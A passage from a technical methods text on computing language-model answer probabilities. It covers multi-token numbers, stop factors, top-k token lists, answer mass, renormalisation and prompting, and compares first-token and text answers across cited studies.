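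Summing the probabilities of an answer's different spellings can also change which answer ranks first. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* gives the example of one option with two spellings at 0.25 each and another with a single spelling at 0.40. The first option has the higher total, 0.50, but greedy generation (temperature zero) would write the second because it always picks the single most likely token. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce the first option half the time and the second 40% of the time, so the sum is the right measure of how likely each answer is. A correctly computed preference can therefore differ from the answer a model writes at temperature zero.

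### When one answer begins another

Some tokenisers split 10 into "1" and "0", so on a scale from 1 to 10, the token "1" at the scored position could be a rating of 1 or the start of 10. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.60, "8" 0.20 and "9" 0.15. After "1" it continues with "0" 90% of the time and stops 10% of the time, and it always stops after 8, 9 and 10.

| Method | Value for 1 | Value for 10 | M | R |
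|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.60 | none | 0.95 | 3.74 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.49 | 6.01 |
| Product times probability of stopping | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 8.85 |

This model usually answers 10, but the first-token method produces a rating below the middle of the scale. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 10 its correct probability of 0.54 but leaves 1 at 0.60, which already includes that 0.54. This double counting raises M to 1.49, which is impossible for a probability and so at least reveals an error. The first-token method's error can't be detected this way, because its M of 0.95 is correct.

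The last row uses a stop factor, the probability that the model stops once it has written the number. Ansari defines the probability of a number n as

$$P(n)=\sum_{v\in\mathcal{T}(n)}\left[\prod_i P(v_i\mid x,\,v_{<i})\right]\times P(\text{stop}\mid x,\,v)$$

x is the prompt, 𝒯(n) is the list of spellings that count as n, and v is one spelling, with tokens v₁, v₂ and so on. The product is the probability that the model writes the whole spelling given the prompt, with each token's probability conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. The stop factor makes writing 1 and writing 17 mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added and compared.

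Reading only the first token can change real results greatly. When Ansari asked Qwen3-4B for a random integer from 1 to 30 and started its reply with "Answer: ", the model gave 17 a probability of 0.980. As Huang and Liu's example showed, this model writes 17 as two tokens, so the first token is almost always "1". Reading only that token would suggest that the model prefers 1, although the probability of the answer 1 is at most 0.02.

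One of Ansari's main findings would be lost under such a reading. He measured 18 lines of open models with at most 8 billion parameters on five number ranges, from 1–5 to 1–100. Base models returned the lowest and highest numbers 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as they returned the numbers in between, on average, and tuned models almost never returned them. Tuned models also avoided multiples of 10, which base models chose about as often as expected from an even spread. But tuning didn't give the models a common favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models and fell in the other five.

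### What counts as stopping

Ansari counts a reply as finished if the next token is an end marker, a newline or a double newline. With the reply started for it and a range of 1 to 5, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the first token "3" a probability of 0.797. But the model almost never stopped after the number, so under this strict rule the total probability of all complete answers was below 0.00005, and Ansari had to leave the model out of his comparison of base and tuned models. If the model went on to write a full stop or a reason for its choice, most readers would still say that it had answered 3. Mistral's answer mass is therefore at least 0.797 if the answer set contains all replies that begin with a number, but practically zero if it contains only replies that consist of nothing else.

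Ansari's rule may also be too generous, because it counts a number followed by a newline as a complete answer, even though a chat model can start a new line and carry on talking. He notes that this could raise the answer mass, and could shift the distribution if a newline is more likely after some numbers than others. He did not repeat the calculation without the newline tokens.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* uses a looser rule for scores from 0 to 24, requiring only that the token after the number is not another digit. This rule distinguishes 1 from 12 and accepts "3." and "3, because" as answers of 3. It is probably the better default for measuring preferences. The strict rule makes more sense for testing whether a model follows an instruction to reply with only a number.

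Neither rule accounts for spellings that the researcher didn't score. A model whose tokeniser has a single token for 17 can usually also write it as "1" followed by "7". Ansari leaves out these variants and doesn't measure their probability, so his figures are lower bounds on the chance that a model writes each number.

Changing the temperature is also harder when answers have several tokens. The renormalised probabilities at temperature 1 are no longer enough, so the researcher has to rescale the logits of the whole vocabulary at each position and then multiply the new probabilities of the answer's tokens. Ansari did this for seven temperatures from stored logits, without running the models again.

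### Options that share a first token

Answer options written in words often begin with the same token. One of the opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues used has the options "Very good for society" and "Very bad for society", along with two that begin with "Somewhat". The first token can show that a model's answer is strong, but not whether it is positive or negative.

Santurkar and colleagues put a letter in front of each option and read the probability of that letter. The alternative is to score the full text of each option with the product formula. This avoids the labels, but it counts only the exact wording. A model might express "Neither good nor bad for society" by writing only "Neither" or by rephrasing the option. Long options have more such variants than short ones, so they tend to lose more probability to unscored wordings.

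When the possible answers are single letters or the digits 0 to 9, no two share a first token and none is the beginning of another. This is a good reason to ask for a rating from 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, since "1" is also the beginning of "10". But the choice of labels can affect the result, and the depression study shows by how much.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* used 11 open models to rate the participants in 189 interviews on an eight-symptom questionnaire. Each symptom is scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more is a positive screen for depression. Combining the models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules gave 880 "raters". The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in total scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. Even among raters that ranked participants reasonably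 well, two drawn at random disagreed on about 40% of screening decisions.

Some of this disagreement came from changes that had nothing to do with the participants:

| Change to the rater | Median share of screening decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Most likely option instead of expected rating | 4% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% |
| Order of the answer letters reversed | 20% |
| A different model | 35% |

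Switching to letters to avoid a token problem could therefore do more harm than the problem does. If a scale needs numbers above 9, keeping the numbers and including a stop factor seems safer.

### Checking the calculation

A tokenisation error produces ordinary-looking probabilities, so the best check is to sample replies and count them. Ansari compared computed probabilities with 5,000 sampled replies from Qwen3-0.6B, at temperature 0.7 and with a range of 1 to 30. The answer mass agreed closely, at 0.1504 computed and 0.1442 sampled, and so did the distribution within the valid answers. The most common number was 15 in both cases, with a computed share of 0.579 of the valid answers and a sampled share of 0.587. About 720 of the samples were valid, so the standard error of the sampled share is around 0.018, well above the difference between the two shares.

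The computed distance from an even spread (0.7075) agreed less closely with the sampled one (0.7280). Ansari attributes the gap to a known bias in which a limited sample tends to look more uneven than the distribution it was drawn from.

This is good evidence that the stop factor worked for that model. It provides little evidence about the omitted spellings, because Qwen3 models appear to write numbers digit by digit and have no single token for 17 as an alternative. Ansari recommends a sampling check for at least one condition per model, but acknowledges that he ran only one in total.

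When the models in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* gave a total score directly, from 0 to 24, the code should have multiplied every number's probability by the stop factor, the chance that no further digit followed. The paper reports that the code did this only for numbers whose tokens begin a longer candidate, such as the 1 that begins 10 to 19. After scoring, the study recalculated the totals of 25 participants under both rules, for four models and five wordings. No expected total changed by more than 0.008 points, and no screening decision changed.

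That is much smaller than the numerical noise in the same data. Running identical prompts in differently composed batches shifted expected totals by up to 0.68 points and changed one decision in 500. A stop factor may still be necessary, however, because the code applied it where it matters most and omitted it for numbers such as 7 or 15, where another digit would have produced a score outside the scale.

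### When only the top tokens are visible

All of these calculations assume access to the full next-token distribution. Ansari studied only open models because, he notes, closed models do not expose their distributions. Some commercial interfaces do return a short list of the most likely tokens. When Santurkar and colleagues ran their study in 2023, OpenAI returned up to 100 and AI21 Labs up to 10. Thelwall and Yang worked with five. Costa and colleagues received 20 from OpenAI for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and used repeated sampling to compare these models with those from other companies.

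An answer that is not on the list still has some probability. Let C be the coverage, the part of the answer mass that is visible. Let r be the probability that the returned tokens leave over, p_min the smallest returned probability and m the number of missing answer tokens. No missing token can be more likely than the last one on the list, and together they cannot exceed the remainder, so

$$C \le M \le C + \min(r,\; m\,p_{\min})$$

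A short list can still determine the answer mass, M, quite precisely. If the listed digits have a total probability of 0.92 and all unlisted tokens together have 0.01, M is between 0.92 and 0.93. Calculating the expected rating also requires a probability for each missing option, which researchers can assign in several ways.

The simplest way to handle answer options missing from the returned list of tokens is to leave them out, which amounts to giving them zero probability. Thelwall and Yang did this by renormalising only the scores on the list. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing option either the remainder, meaning the probability not assigned to the returned tokens, or the smallest returned probability, whichever was lower. This is an upper bound on the option's true probability. Costa and colleagues always used the smallest returned probability. A researcher could also divide the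 remainder equally among the missing options, or give each one the same fixed floor, such as 0.0001.

We can compare these rules on two examples, both with a 1-to-5 question and an interface that returns five tokens. In the first, the list contains "4" at 0.55, "5" at 0.25, "3" at 0.12, "I" at 0.04 and "The" at 0.03. Ratings 1 and 2 are missing, and all unlisted tokens together have a probability of 0.01. In the second, the model is about to write prose, and the list contains "I" at 0.60, "As" at 0.20, "The" at 0.10, "4" at 0.03 and "My" at 0.02. Four ratings are missing, and the unlisted tokens together have a probability of 0.05.

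| Rule for each missing option | Value, first case | R, first case | Value, second case | R, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Fixed floor | 0.0001 | 4.14 | 0.0001 | 3.98 |
| Equal share of the remainder | 0.005 | 4.11 | 0.0125 | 3.22 |
| Santurkar and colleagues' upper bound | 0.01 | 4.09 | 0.02 | 3.09 |
| Smallest returned value | 0.03 | 3.98 | 0.02 | 3.09 |

With high coverage the rules nearly agree, but two of the results are impossible. In the first case, the true R must lie between 4.11 and 4.14, because the two missing ratings share at most 0.01 of probability. Santurkar and colleagues' rule assigns 0.01 to each, which is a valid upper bound for either rating alone but not for both at once. The rule that uses the smallest returned value assigns them 0.06 in total, six times what is available. Scaling the added values down to fit within the remaining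 probability would fix both rules.

When coverage is low, the rating depends largely on the choice of rule. In the second case, the only observed value is a probability of 0.03 on "4", and the true R could be anywhere from 2.57 to 4.40. Leaving out the missing options makes the model look certain of a 4. Filling them in with their upper bounds pulls the rating towards the middle of the scale, which looks like moderation but is an effect of the rule. Reporting the possible range is more honest than choosing one of these numbers. Some researchers instead discard responses with low coverage, which has its own problems.

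Costa and colleagues tested how much their rule mattered by replacing the smallest returned value with nearly zero. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the most affected of the five OpenAI models, this changed the robustness score by less than 0.004 at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. Their prompt told the model to start its reply with a digit, so the digits probably held nearly all the probability and the twentieth token very little. The test suggests that the rule matters little for prompts like theirs, but it doesn't show this for a model that opens its reply with a sentence.

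A short list of top tokens is more likely to miss answers when a question has many options. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had models simulate survey respondents from 59 countries, using the 20 most likely first tokens and a rule based on that of Santurkar and colleagues. The questions on ethical values have ten options on average, and ten options would take up all 20 places if each letter has one token with a leading space and one without.

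Jian and colleagues compared their distributions with 100 sampled replies per prompt for four open models. The average similarity was 0.980, where 1 is a perfect match. This supports the method as a whole for their prompts, which included three worked examples of single-letter answers. But it hardly tests the rule for missing options. An option outside the top 20 has a probability of at most 1/21, and usually far less, so it would rarely appear in 100 replies.

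Answers with several tokens are also harder to measure. The probability of such an answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so comparing answers requires token probabilities even for those the model did not write. An interface that returns token probabilities only along the generated reply does not provide these.

The rule for assigning a probability to a missing answer token matters most for log-odds, even when coverage is nearly complete. Suppose a forced choice returns a list of tokens that gives "A" a probability of 0.98, omits "B", and ends with a token at 0.000001. Assigning B that smallest returned value gives log-odds of 13.8 in favour of A. A fixed floor of 0.0001 gives 9.2, and zero makes the log-odds infinite. The choice probability for A is above 0.999 in all three cases, so the rules barely differ on that scale. In a least-squares Bradley–Terry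 fit, however, the gap of 4.6 between the first two rules could be larger than many real differences between options.

Using the smallest returned value also makes the log-odds depend on where each list ends. If the last token for another pair has a probability of 0.0001, the same rule gives log-odds of 9.2, although the model may favour A just as strongly. When B is missing from most lists, the fitted utilities mainly reflect the probabilities of the last tokens, most of which have nothing to do with either option. The log-odds are known only to be at least 13.8 for the first pair and at least 9.2 for the second, so fitting them as exact values will produce differences in preference strength that the model may not have.

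## What the total probability on the answers says about validity

The answer mass M is the probability that the model gives one of the permitted answers at the scored position. If S is the answer set and x is the text up to that position, then

$$M = \sum_{a \in S} P(a \mid x)$$

Here P(a | x) adds up the probabilities of all the counted spellings of answer a, with a stop factor where one answer can begin another. The sum uses the probabilities at temperature 1, before any renormalising. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, call M the probability mass on answer choices. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* treats it as a measure of how completely the model followed the requested format. That is probably the safest reading. M describes compliance at one position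 and relates only indirectly to the validity of a preference.

### Whether the model answers, and which answer it favours

The probability of answer a is P(a | x) = M × q(a), where M is the probability that the model gives any of the answers at this position, and q(a) is its preference for a after renormalising.

Answer mass and accuracy depend mainly on different parts of the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and left out either the question or the list of answers. Showing the answers raised the average answer mass from 0 to 67%, but accuracy by only 6 percentage points. Showing the question raised accuracy by an average of 12 points and answer mass by only 3. So a model can pick up the form of an answer from the list and still have little ability to identify the right one.

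Log-odds discard the total probability on the answers, just as renormalising does. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses log-odds to measure a model's choice between two flights, and replaces words in the prompt with placeholders in many combinations to find out how much each word contributes. When every word is a placeholder, the prompt no longer contains an instruction to answer with a letter, but the log-odds still have a value. For one model, Muse Glimmer, the letter B in the instruction to answer A or B had more influence than any other part of the prompt, including the prices and travel times. The log-odds between two letters can evidently reflect much besides a preference between flights.

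### How far the missing probability could move the result

Suppose that every reply that does not begin with a rating gives one later on, and let X be the average of those later ratings. The overall rating, taken across everything the model might write, is then

$$R_{\text{all}} = M R + (1-M)X$$

The distribution at the scored position does not reveal X, but X cannot lie outside the scale. If the scale runs from L to H,

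$$M R + (1-M)L \;\le\; R_{\text{all}} \;\le\; M R + (1-M)H$$

In the running example, M is 0.40 and R is 3.575 on a scale from 1 to 5. The lower bound is 1.43 + 0.60 × 1 = 2.03 and the upper bound is 1.43 + 0.60 × 5 = 4.43. The model could on the whole dislike the task or like it a lot. The table keeps R at 3.575 and varies M:

| Answer mass | Lowest overall rating | Highest overall rating | Width |
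|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.10 | 4.94 | 3.84 |
| 0.40 | 2.03 | 4.43 | 2.40 |
| 0.80 | 3.06 | 3.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 3.32 | 3.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 3.55 | 3.59 | 0.04 |

The width is always (1 − M) times the length of the scale. With a cutoff of 0.90, as in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a rating from 1 to 5 could therefore be off by at most 0.4 points.

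These are worst cases. Subtracting R from the overall rating gives the actual error of the usual calculation:

$$R_{\text{all}} - R = (1-M)(X-R)$$

Answer mass, M, limits how wrong R can be, but the actual error also depends on how much the average later rating differs from the average immediate one. If the two averages are equal, the error is zero even when M is 0.01.

Researchers usually want to compare ratings, which requires more answer mass than roughly estimating one rating. Suppose two tasks on the 1-to-5 scale have the same M and their expected ratings differ by d. The bounds on the two ratings don't overlap if M is above 4/(4 + d), but do otherwise. This threshold is about 0.89 for a difference of half a point and 0.98 for a tenth of a point.

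For a choice between A and B, the overall probability of A lies between M × q(A), if every other reply ends in B, and M × q(A) + 1 − M, if every other reply ends in A. If q(A) is above one half, the preference cannot reverse as long as the lower bound stays above one half too:

$$M\,q(A) > \tfrac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M > \frac{1}{2\,q(A)}$$

| Choice probability of A | Answer mass needed to rule out a reversal |
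|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 |

The weaker a preference is, the more answer mass it needs to rule out a reversal. If the answer mass is below 0.5, the remaining probability could reverse any preference, however strong. In the toy vocabulary, "Sure" has a probability of 0.976, so the overall probability of A could be anything from 0.02 to 0.99.

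Wiegreffe and colleagues derived a form of the same condition that also works for more than two options. The missing probability must be smaller than the gap between the top two answers. In their example, a question about what to use to submerge oneself in water, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The missing 0.10 could raise "puddle" to 0.45 at most, so "whirlpool bath" stays ahead. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, the condition held for at least 95% of questions in the instruction-tuned models they tested.

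Some studies fill in X with an assumption. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, has a scoring rule that spreads the missing probability evenly over the options. Applied to the renormalised probabilities of the running example, this gives 0.40 × 3.575 + 0.60 × 3 = 3.23, halfway between the bounds. *STEER-ME* then applies a softmax to the mixed probabilities. Taken literally, this flattens them much further, so that a model certain of one option out of four would end up with 0.48 on it. Jian and colleagues use an even distribution only as a fallback, when none of the permitted letters has a usable probability. Both rules treat a model that does not answer as indifferent. This is a reasonable penalty when scoring accuracy, but when measuring preferences it amounts to a claim that the model is indifferent, usually made without evidence.

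### Whether a preference at low answer mass means anything

One view is that the conditional preference is well defined at any answer mass. If a program rules out every token except A and B by setting all the other logits to minus infinity, softmax returns exactly q(A) and q(B), whether M was 0.99 or one billionth. On this view, low answer mass shows only that the model was more likely to write something else first.

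*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this position. It examines lm-polygraph, an open library for estimating how likely a model's answers are to be correct. One of the library's measures shows a model a question with the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. On 500 MMLU questions, the median total probability of "True" and "False" was at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for three Qwen3 models. Correct answers scored higher than wrong ones 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the same position to sum to 1, the figure rose to 66.0%. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, it rose from 47.3% to 86.0%.

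The library's raw score is the product of M and q(True), and M presumably varied from question to question for reasons unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Dividing by M removed that variation. This is a good reason to keep M and q(True) separate, and it shows that a ratio can be informative even when both of its terms are tiny.

A renormalised score with very low answer mass is not always useful. In another experiment by Guo and colleagues, a renormalised forecast of whether a reader would answer correctly also had a tiny answer mass, and it ranked the outcomes no better than chance. Because answer mass was very low in both cases, it did not distinguish the useful score from the useless one. Only comparing the scores with the outcomes showed which was useful, and a model's own preferences have no outcomes to compare with.

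Ansari takes the opposing position, with separate arguments for cases where answer mass is low and where it is near zero. He argues that when M is 0.03, the renormalised distribution is numerically sound but describes only the 3% of occasions on which the model follows the instruction. In his data, the base version of Mistral-7B was closer to an even spread over the numbers 1 to 30 than any other model, at a distance of 0.061, but its answer mass was 0.027. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, was almost as even at 0.063 and had an answer mass of 0.995, so only the OLMo result supports the claim that a model chooses numbers almost evenly.

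Ansari argues that when the total probability on the answers is below 0.0001, the distribution is a ratio of near-zero quantities whose shape comes from floating-point residue (rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic). Whether this happens depends on how the program does the calculation. A common 16-bit format, float16, cannot hold a positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a program that stores probabilities in it will round smaller ones to zero. A program that works with logarithms avoids this, because the logarithm of even 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ is only about −32.7. The logits themselves are still rounded. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can turn a choice probability of 0.50 into 0.53. But that error depends on the size of the logits and is just as large when the model is about to answer.

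Guo and colleagues' results at 10⁻¹⁰ are also evidence against the general residue argument, since rounding errors would not favor correct answers. A better reason to distrust ratios between such small probabilities is how language models are trained. Each training step corrects a token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, unless that token is the one that comes next. If "A" and "B" each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in some context and never occur there, training has practically no effect on the ratio between them in that context. Any information in the ratio must carry over from contexts where the letters were likely. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly note that language models are generally not well calibrated for tokens of very low probability.

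The conditional preference therefore supports a prediction about a system that permits only A or B at this position. It can also be used to rank items if an outside check confirms the ranking. It does not show which answer the model would give if its output were unrestricted. Suppose that, after "Sure", the model in the toy example chooses B nine times out of ten. Its conditional preference for A is 0.73, but its overall probability of choosing A is 0.018 + 0.976 × 0.1, or about 0.12.

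The equivalence with forbidding other tokens also requires each answer to be a single token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) altered models' internal activity to recover the right answers to factual questions they had answered wrongly. This produced the right first token in 82.7 to 92.5% of cases, but the whole answer was correct in only 30.5 to 38.0%. So when options are written out in words, a preference between first tokens may not reflect which answer the model prefers.

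Ansari's minority argument supports leaving a low-mass reading out of an account of how the model typically behaves. It does not show that the model has no preference, or that its usual preference differs from that reading.

### What the missing probability consists of

The bounds assume that nothing is known about the missing probability. In practice, a researcher can usually learn a lot about it from the most likely tokens and some full replies.

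| First token | How the reply might go on | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure", "The" | "Sure! I would give this a 4." | Delays it |
| Space, line break, asterisk | The digit 4, perhaps in bold | Delays it by a token or two |
| Marker that opens reasoning | Several paragraphs, then 4 | Delays it and may change it |
| "I", "As" | "I don't have personal preferences." | Often declines to give one |
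| "Four", "Neither" | "Neither of these tasks." | Expresses a preference itself |
| Letter or number that fits another question | "C" | Answers something else first |

Conversational openings can hold most of the first-token probability even after a prompt that asks for only a number. In response to Ansari's request, Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning turned off gave "Sure" a probability of 0.407, "Let" 0.192 and "I" 0.071. Thelwall and Yang warn against assuming that the first token is the answer, because it may belong to a preliminary comment.

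Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found the same in GPT-4. They gave models statements such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked for the probability, in percent, that Sonia attaches to rain. Both ChatGPT and GPT-4 put most of the probability on numbers. When GPT-4 put less on numbers, its likely tokens tended to include "Given", "The" and "And". "Given" and "The" could easily begin a sentence that restates the situation and ends in a percentage, but they could also begin a comment with no number, and the first token alone isn't enough to tell which.

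Belem and colleagues put the leftover probability in a separate category labelled −1 instead of renormalising. This is better than hiding the non-answers, but one of their measures, the distance between two sets of answers, treats −1 as a position on the scale, next to 0%. Its stated maximum is 101, the distance from −1 to 100. A non-answer therefore counts as a large error for a statement containing "almost certain" but a small one for a statement containing "highly unlikely".

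There is some evidence that a delay is harmless, but it comes from maths problems and is weaker for preferences. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* had the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B solve maths problems after replacing its usual opening with a less likely one. Correctness hardly varied across the openings, even though the twentieth most likely had a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁷. A capable model can return to the one right answer to a maths problem from almost any opening, but a question about which task it would rather do has no right answer to return to. A reply that begins with "Sure" may well lead to a choice where one that begins with "I" leads to a refusal.

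Reasoning markers also delay the answer, but in this case the model may change its answer while it reasons. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) calculates a model's confidence in a letter before and after renormalising, and points out that neither figure measures the probability of the answer at the end of the reasoning. When the answer mass is near zero, the bounds also cover the whole scale.

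A refusal declines to answer, so it has no place in an average of answers, and the bounds change accordingly. If D is the probability of refusing and 1 − M − D is the probability of a delayed answer, the average rating among all the answers that the model does give is

$$\frac{M R + (1-M-D)X}{1-D}$$

Suppose that refusals account for 0.45 of the missing 0.60 in the running example, and delays for the other 0.15. The average rating then lies between 2.87 and 3.96, instead of between 2.03 and 4.43. This narrower range describes only the 55% of replies that contain a rating, so a researcher should report the refusal rate next to it. Refusals can also be evidence of preferences. A model that refuses to choose between two harmful tasks may be expressing an aversion to both, and this is arguably clearer evidence than the ratio between the probabilities of the two letters.

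Other missing tokens state an answer in words the researcher did not count. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same limited probability. If only "computer" is in the answer set, the probability on "PC" is lost although it expresses the same answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues show that the total lost in this way cannot exceed 1 − M. In preference questions, replies such as "Neither", "Both" or "It depends" are a bigger problem, because they express views that the answer set does not include. Renormalising makes a model that gives such replies appear to favour A or B.

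The missing probability can also be on answers to a different question. In the experiment with "True" and "False", the most likely token was an answer letter from A to D on 387 of the 500 MMLU questions for the smallest Qwen3 model, 496 for the middle one and all 500 for the largest. On well over a hundred questions per model, that letter was C or D. The true-or-false question offered only A and B as labels, so the models had begun to answer the MMLU question quoted in the prompt.

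Sampling replies gives a direct estimate of X, and a modest sample can be enough. If 100 replies that begin with something other than a digit contain ratings with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of X has a standard error of 0.1. In the overall rating this error is multiplied by 1 − M, which reduces it to 0.06 in the running example. Sampling can therefore replace bounds 2.4 points apart with an estimate accurate to about a tenth of a point.

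### The comparisons of 2024

Two papers from 2024, by largely the same team, tested how well first-token probabilities match what models write. For the survey comparison in *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues put 414 poll questions about public issues to six models released in 2023. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and counted "Refused" as one of the options. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies identified which option the model chose in each written reply, and it agreed with the human labels 99% of the time.

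The 66% mismatch rate for the smallest Llama 2 model came from the loosest instruction. Stricter wording, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, made first-token and text answers agree more often for every model but one, though mismatches remained. Refusals explained a good part of the disagreement, but a considerable number of mismatches did not involve them. Llama2-7b-Chat refused to answer about half of the questions, and the 70-billion-parameter version refused fewer than 10%.

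One instruction included a formatting example that ended in "Answer: C". With this example, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the instruction asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. The example shifted the ratios between the letters, so anyone reading only the probabilities would have concluded that the model strongly favoured whichever option was labelled C.

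Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods on MMLU, where there are right answers:

| Model | Cases where the answers differ | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
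| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

The text answers were more accurate than the letter probabilities for every model, so they were the better guide to what the models knew. But overall accuracy doesn't show most of the disagreement between the two methods. For the smallest Llama 2 model, they gave different answers to half of the questions, yet their accuracy differed by only 6 points, because many of the differences were between two wrong answers or cancelled out. Survey averages could likewise match even when many individual answers differ. Llama2-7b-Chat also refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios", so its text answers scored zero there, although the ratios between letter probabilities still gave an answer to each question.

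For five of the six models, written answers also varied less than first-token answers when the options were reordered. Wang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if a model gives the same answer in all ten orders. Under the loosest instruction, Llama2-7b-Chat had an entropy of 1.19 for first-token answers and 0.41 for text. Refusals may explain part of this difference, since a model that refuses a question in every order has zero entropy. Mixtral's text varied more than its first-token answers, with an entropy of 0.68 compared with 0.52.

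*Look at the Text* followed up by testing stability on MMLU with typing errors, swapped letters, swapped words and reordered options. It kept three of the earlier models and added Google's Gemma-7B, whose first-token and text answers differed in 56.8% of cases. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text. When the options were reordered, the entropy of its answers was 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by text. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the only model with a low mismatch rate, both figures were 0.52. The advantage of text answers grew with the mismatch rate and was very small when the model began its answer with a letter anyway.

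Some of the mismatch came from reading the wrong position. Llama 2 always began its reply with a space token, and Gemma usually began with "Answer:" before giving the letter. *Look at the Text* therefore also read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. The answers from these positions were slightly more stable, but still less stable than the text answers. The paper also tested PriDe, a statistical correction that removes a model's general bias towards particular letters. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the text answers were still less biased than the corrected probabilities. Such a correction only redistributes probability among the letters, so it doesn't address probability on other tokens.

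Both papers compare which option ranks first, not the options' total probability, so they don't show how much total probability is enough for the two methods to agree.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full comparison on survey questions with current models, though newer evidence covers parts of it. Mismatches arise because a researcher considers only the permitted letters when the likely token is something else, not because the calculation is wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the model generated the token computed as most likely in 97.4 to 100% of cases. Agreement can be very good when a prompt leads straight to a letter, as in Jian and colleagues' simulated surveys, which used three worked examples.

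The Qwen3 models date from 2025, however, and they hardly ever put "True" or "False" first when a quoted question competed for the same position. The problem persisted in the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which gave the two words a median probability of about one in a million on the same MMLU questions. Mismatch declined from the smallest to the largest Llama 2 model, but that is a poor basis for assuming that a newer or larger model will answer at the scored position, so the answer mass has to be measured again for each model and prompt.

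## Prompting the model so that an answer comes next

When a response has low answer mass M, researchers can often raise M by changing the text before the scored position. They can word the instruction more strictly, add worked examples, start the model's reply for it (a prefill), switch off its reasoning, or score the answer after the reasoning ends. Each of these changes the text from which the model computes its logits, including those of A and B, so the renormalised preference can change as well as M. A mask, which forbids every token outside the answer set, does not change the text.

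### What a mask can and cannot do

For single-token answers, a mask gives exactly the same probabilities as renormalising, so it adds no information about the preference. M is always 1 under a mask, so a researcher who wants to know its original value has to record it before applying the mask. Sampling replies under a mask is riskier, because every reply will be A or B even if the model would otherwise have refused every time.

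Masking and renormalising can give different results if an answer has several tokens and the program applies the mask at each one. Suppose the permitted ratings are 8 and 10, and the model gives the first tokens "8" and "1" a probability of 0.10 each. After "1", it writes "0" only 20% of the time. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 10, and renormalising gives 10 a share of 0.17. With a mask at each step, the model picks "1" half the time and then has to write "0", so the share of 10 rises to 0.50.

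### Stricter instructions and worked examples

Telling a model to reply with only a letter is the simplest remedy, but its effects are hard to predict. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on 14 collections of multiple-choice questions, with and without an added request to answer only with one of the listed options. It took the most probable letter as the model's answer and ignored all other tokens, so any change in accuracy comes from a change in the letters' relative probabilities. On MMLU, the request raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's from 65.1% to 58.1%. Four models improved and four got worse, so an instruction about format alone changed which answers the models favoured.

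Worked examples raise answer mass more reliably. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave their six older models between zero and eight solved questions before the real one. A single example that listed its answer options was enough to raise M substantially, and when the options had letters, M came close to 100% in every model. Accuracy did not follow. The table gives the rank correlation between average answer mass and accuracy on MMLU, across prompt formats and numbers of examples:

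| Model | Training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | Base | −0.84 |
| OPT 30B | Base | −0.84 |
| GPT-3 davinci | Base | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-instruct-beta) | Instruction-tuned | 0.47 |
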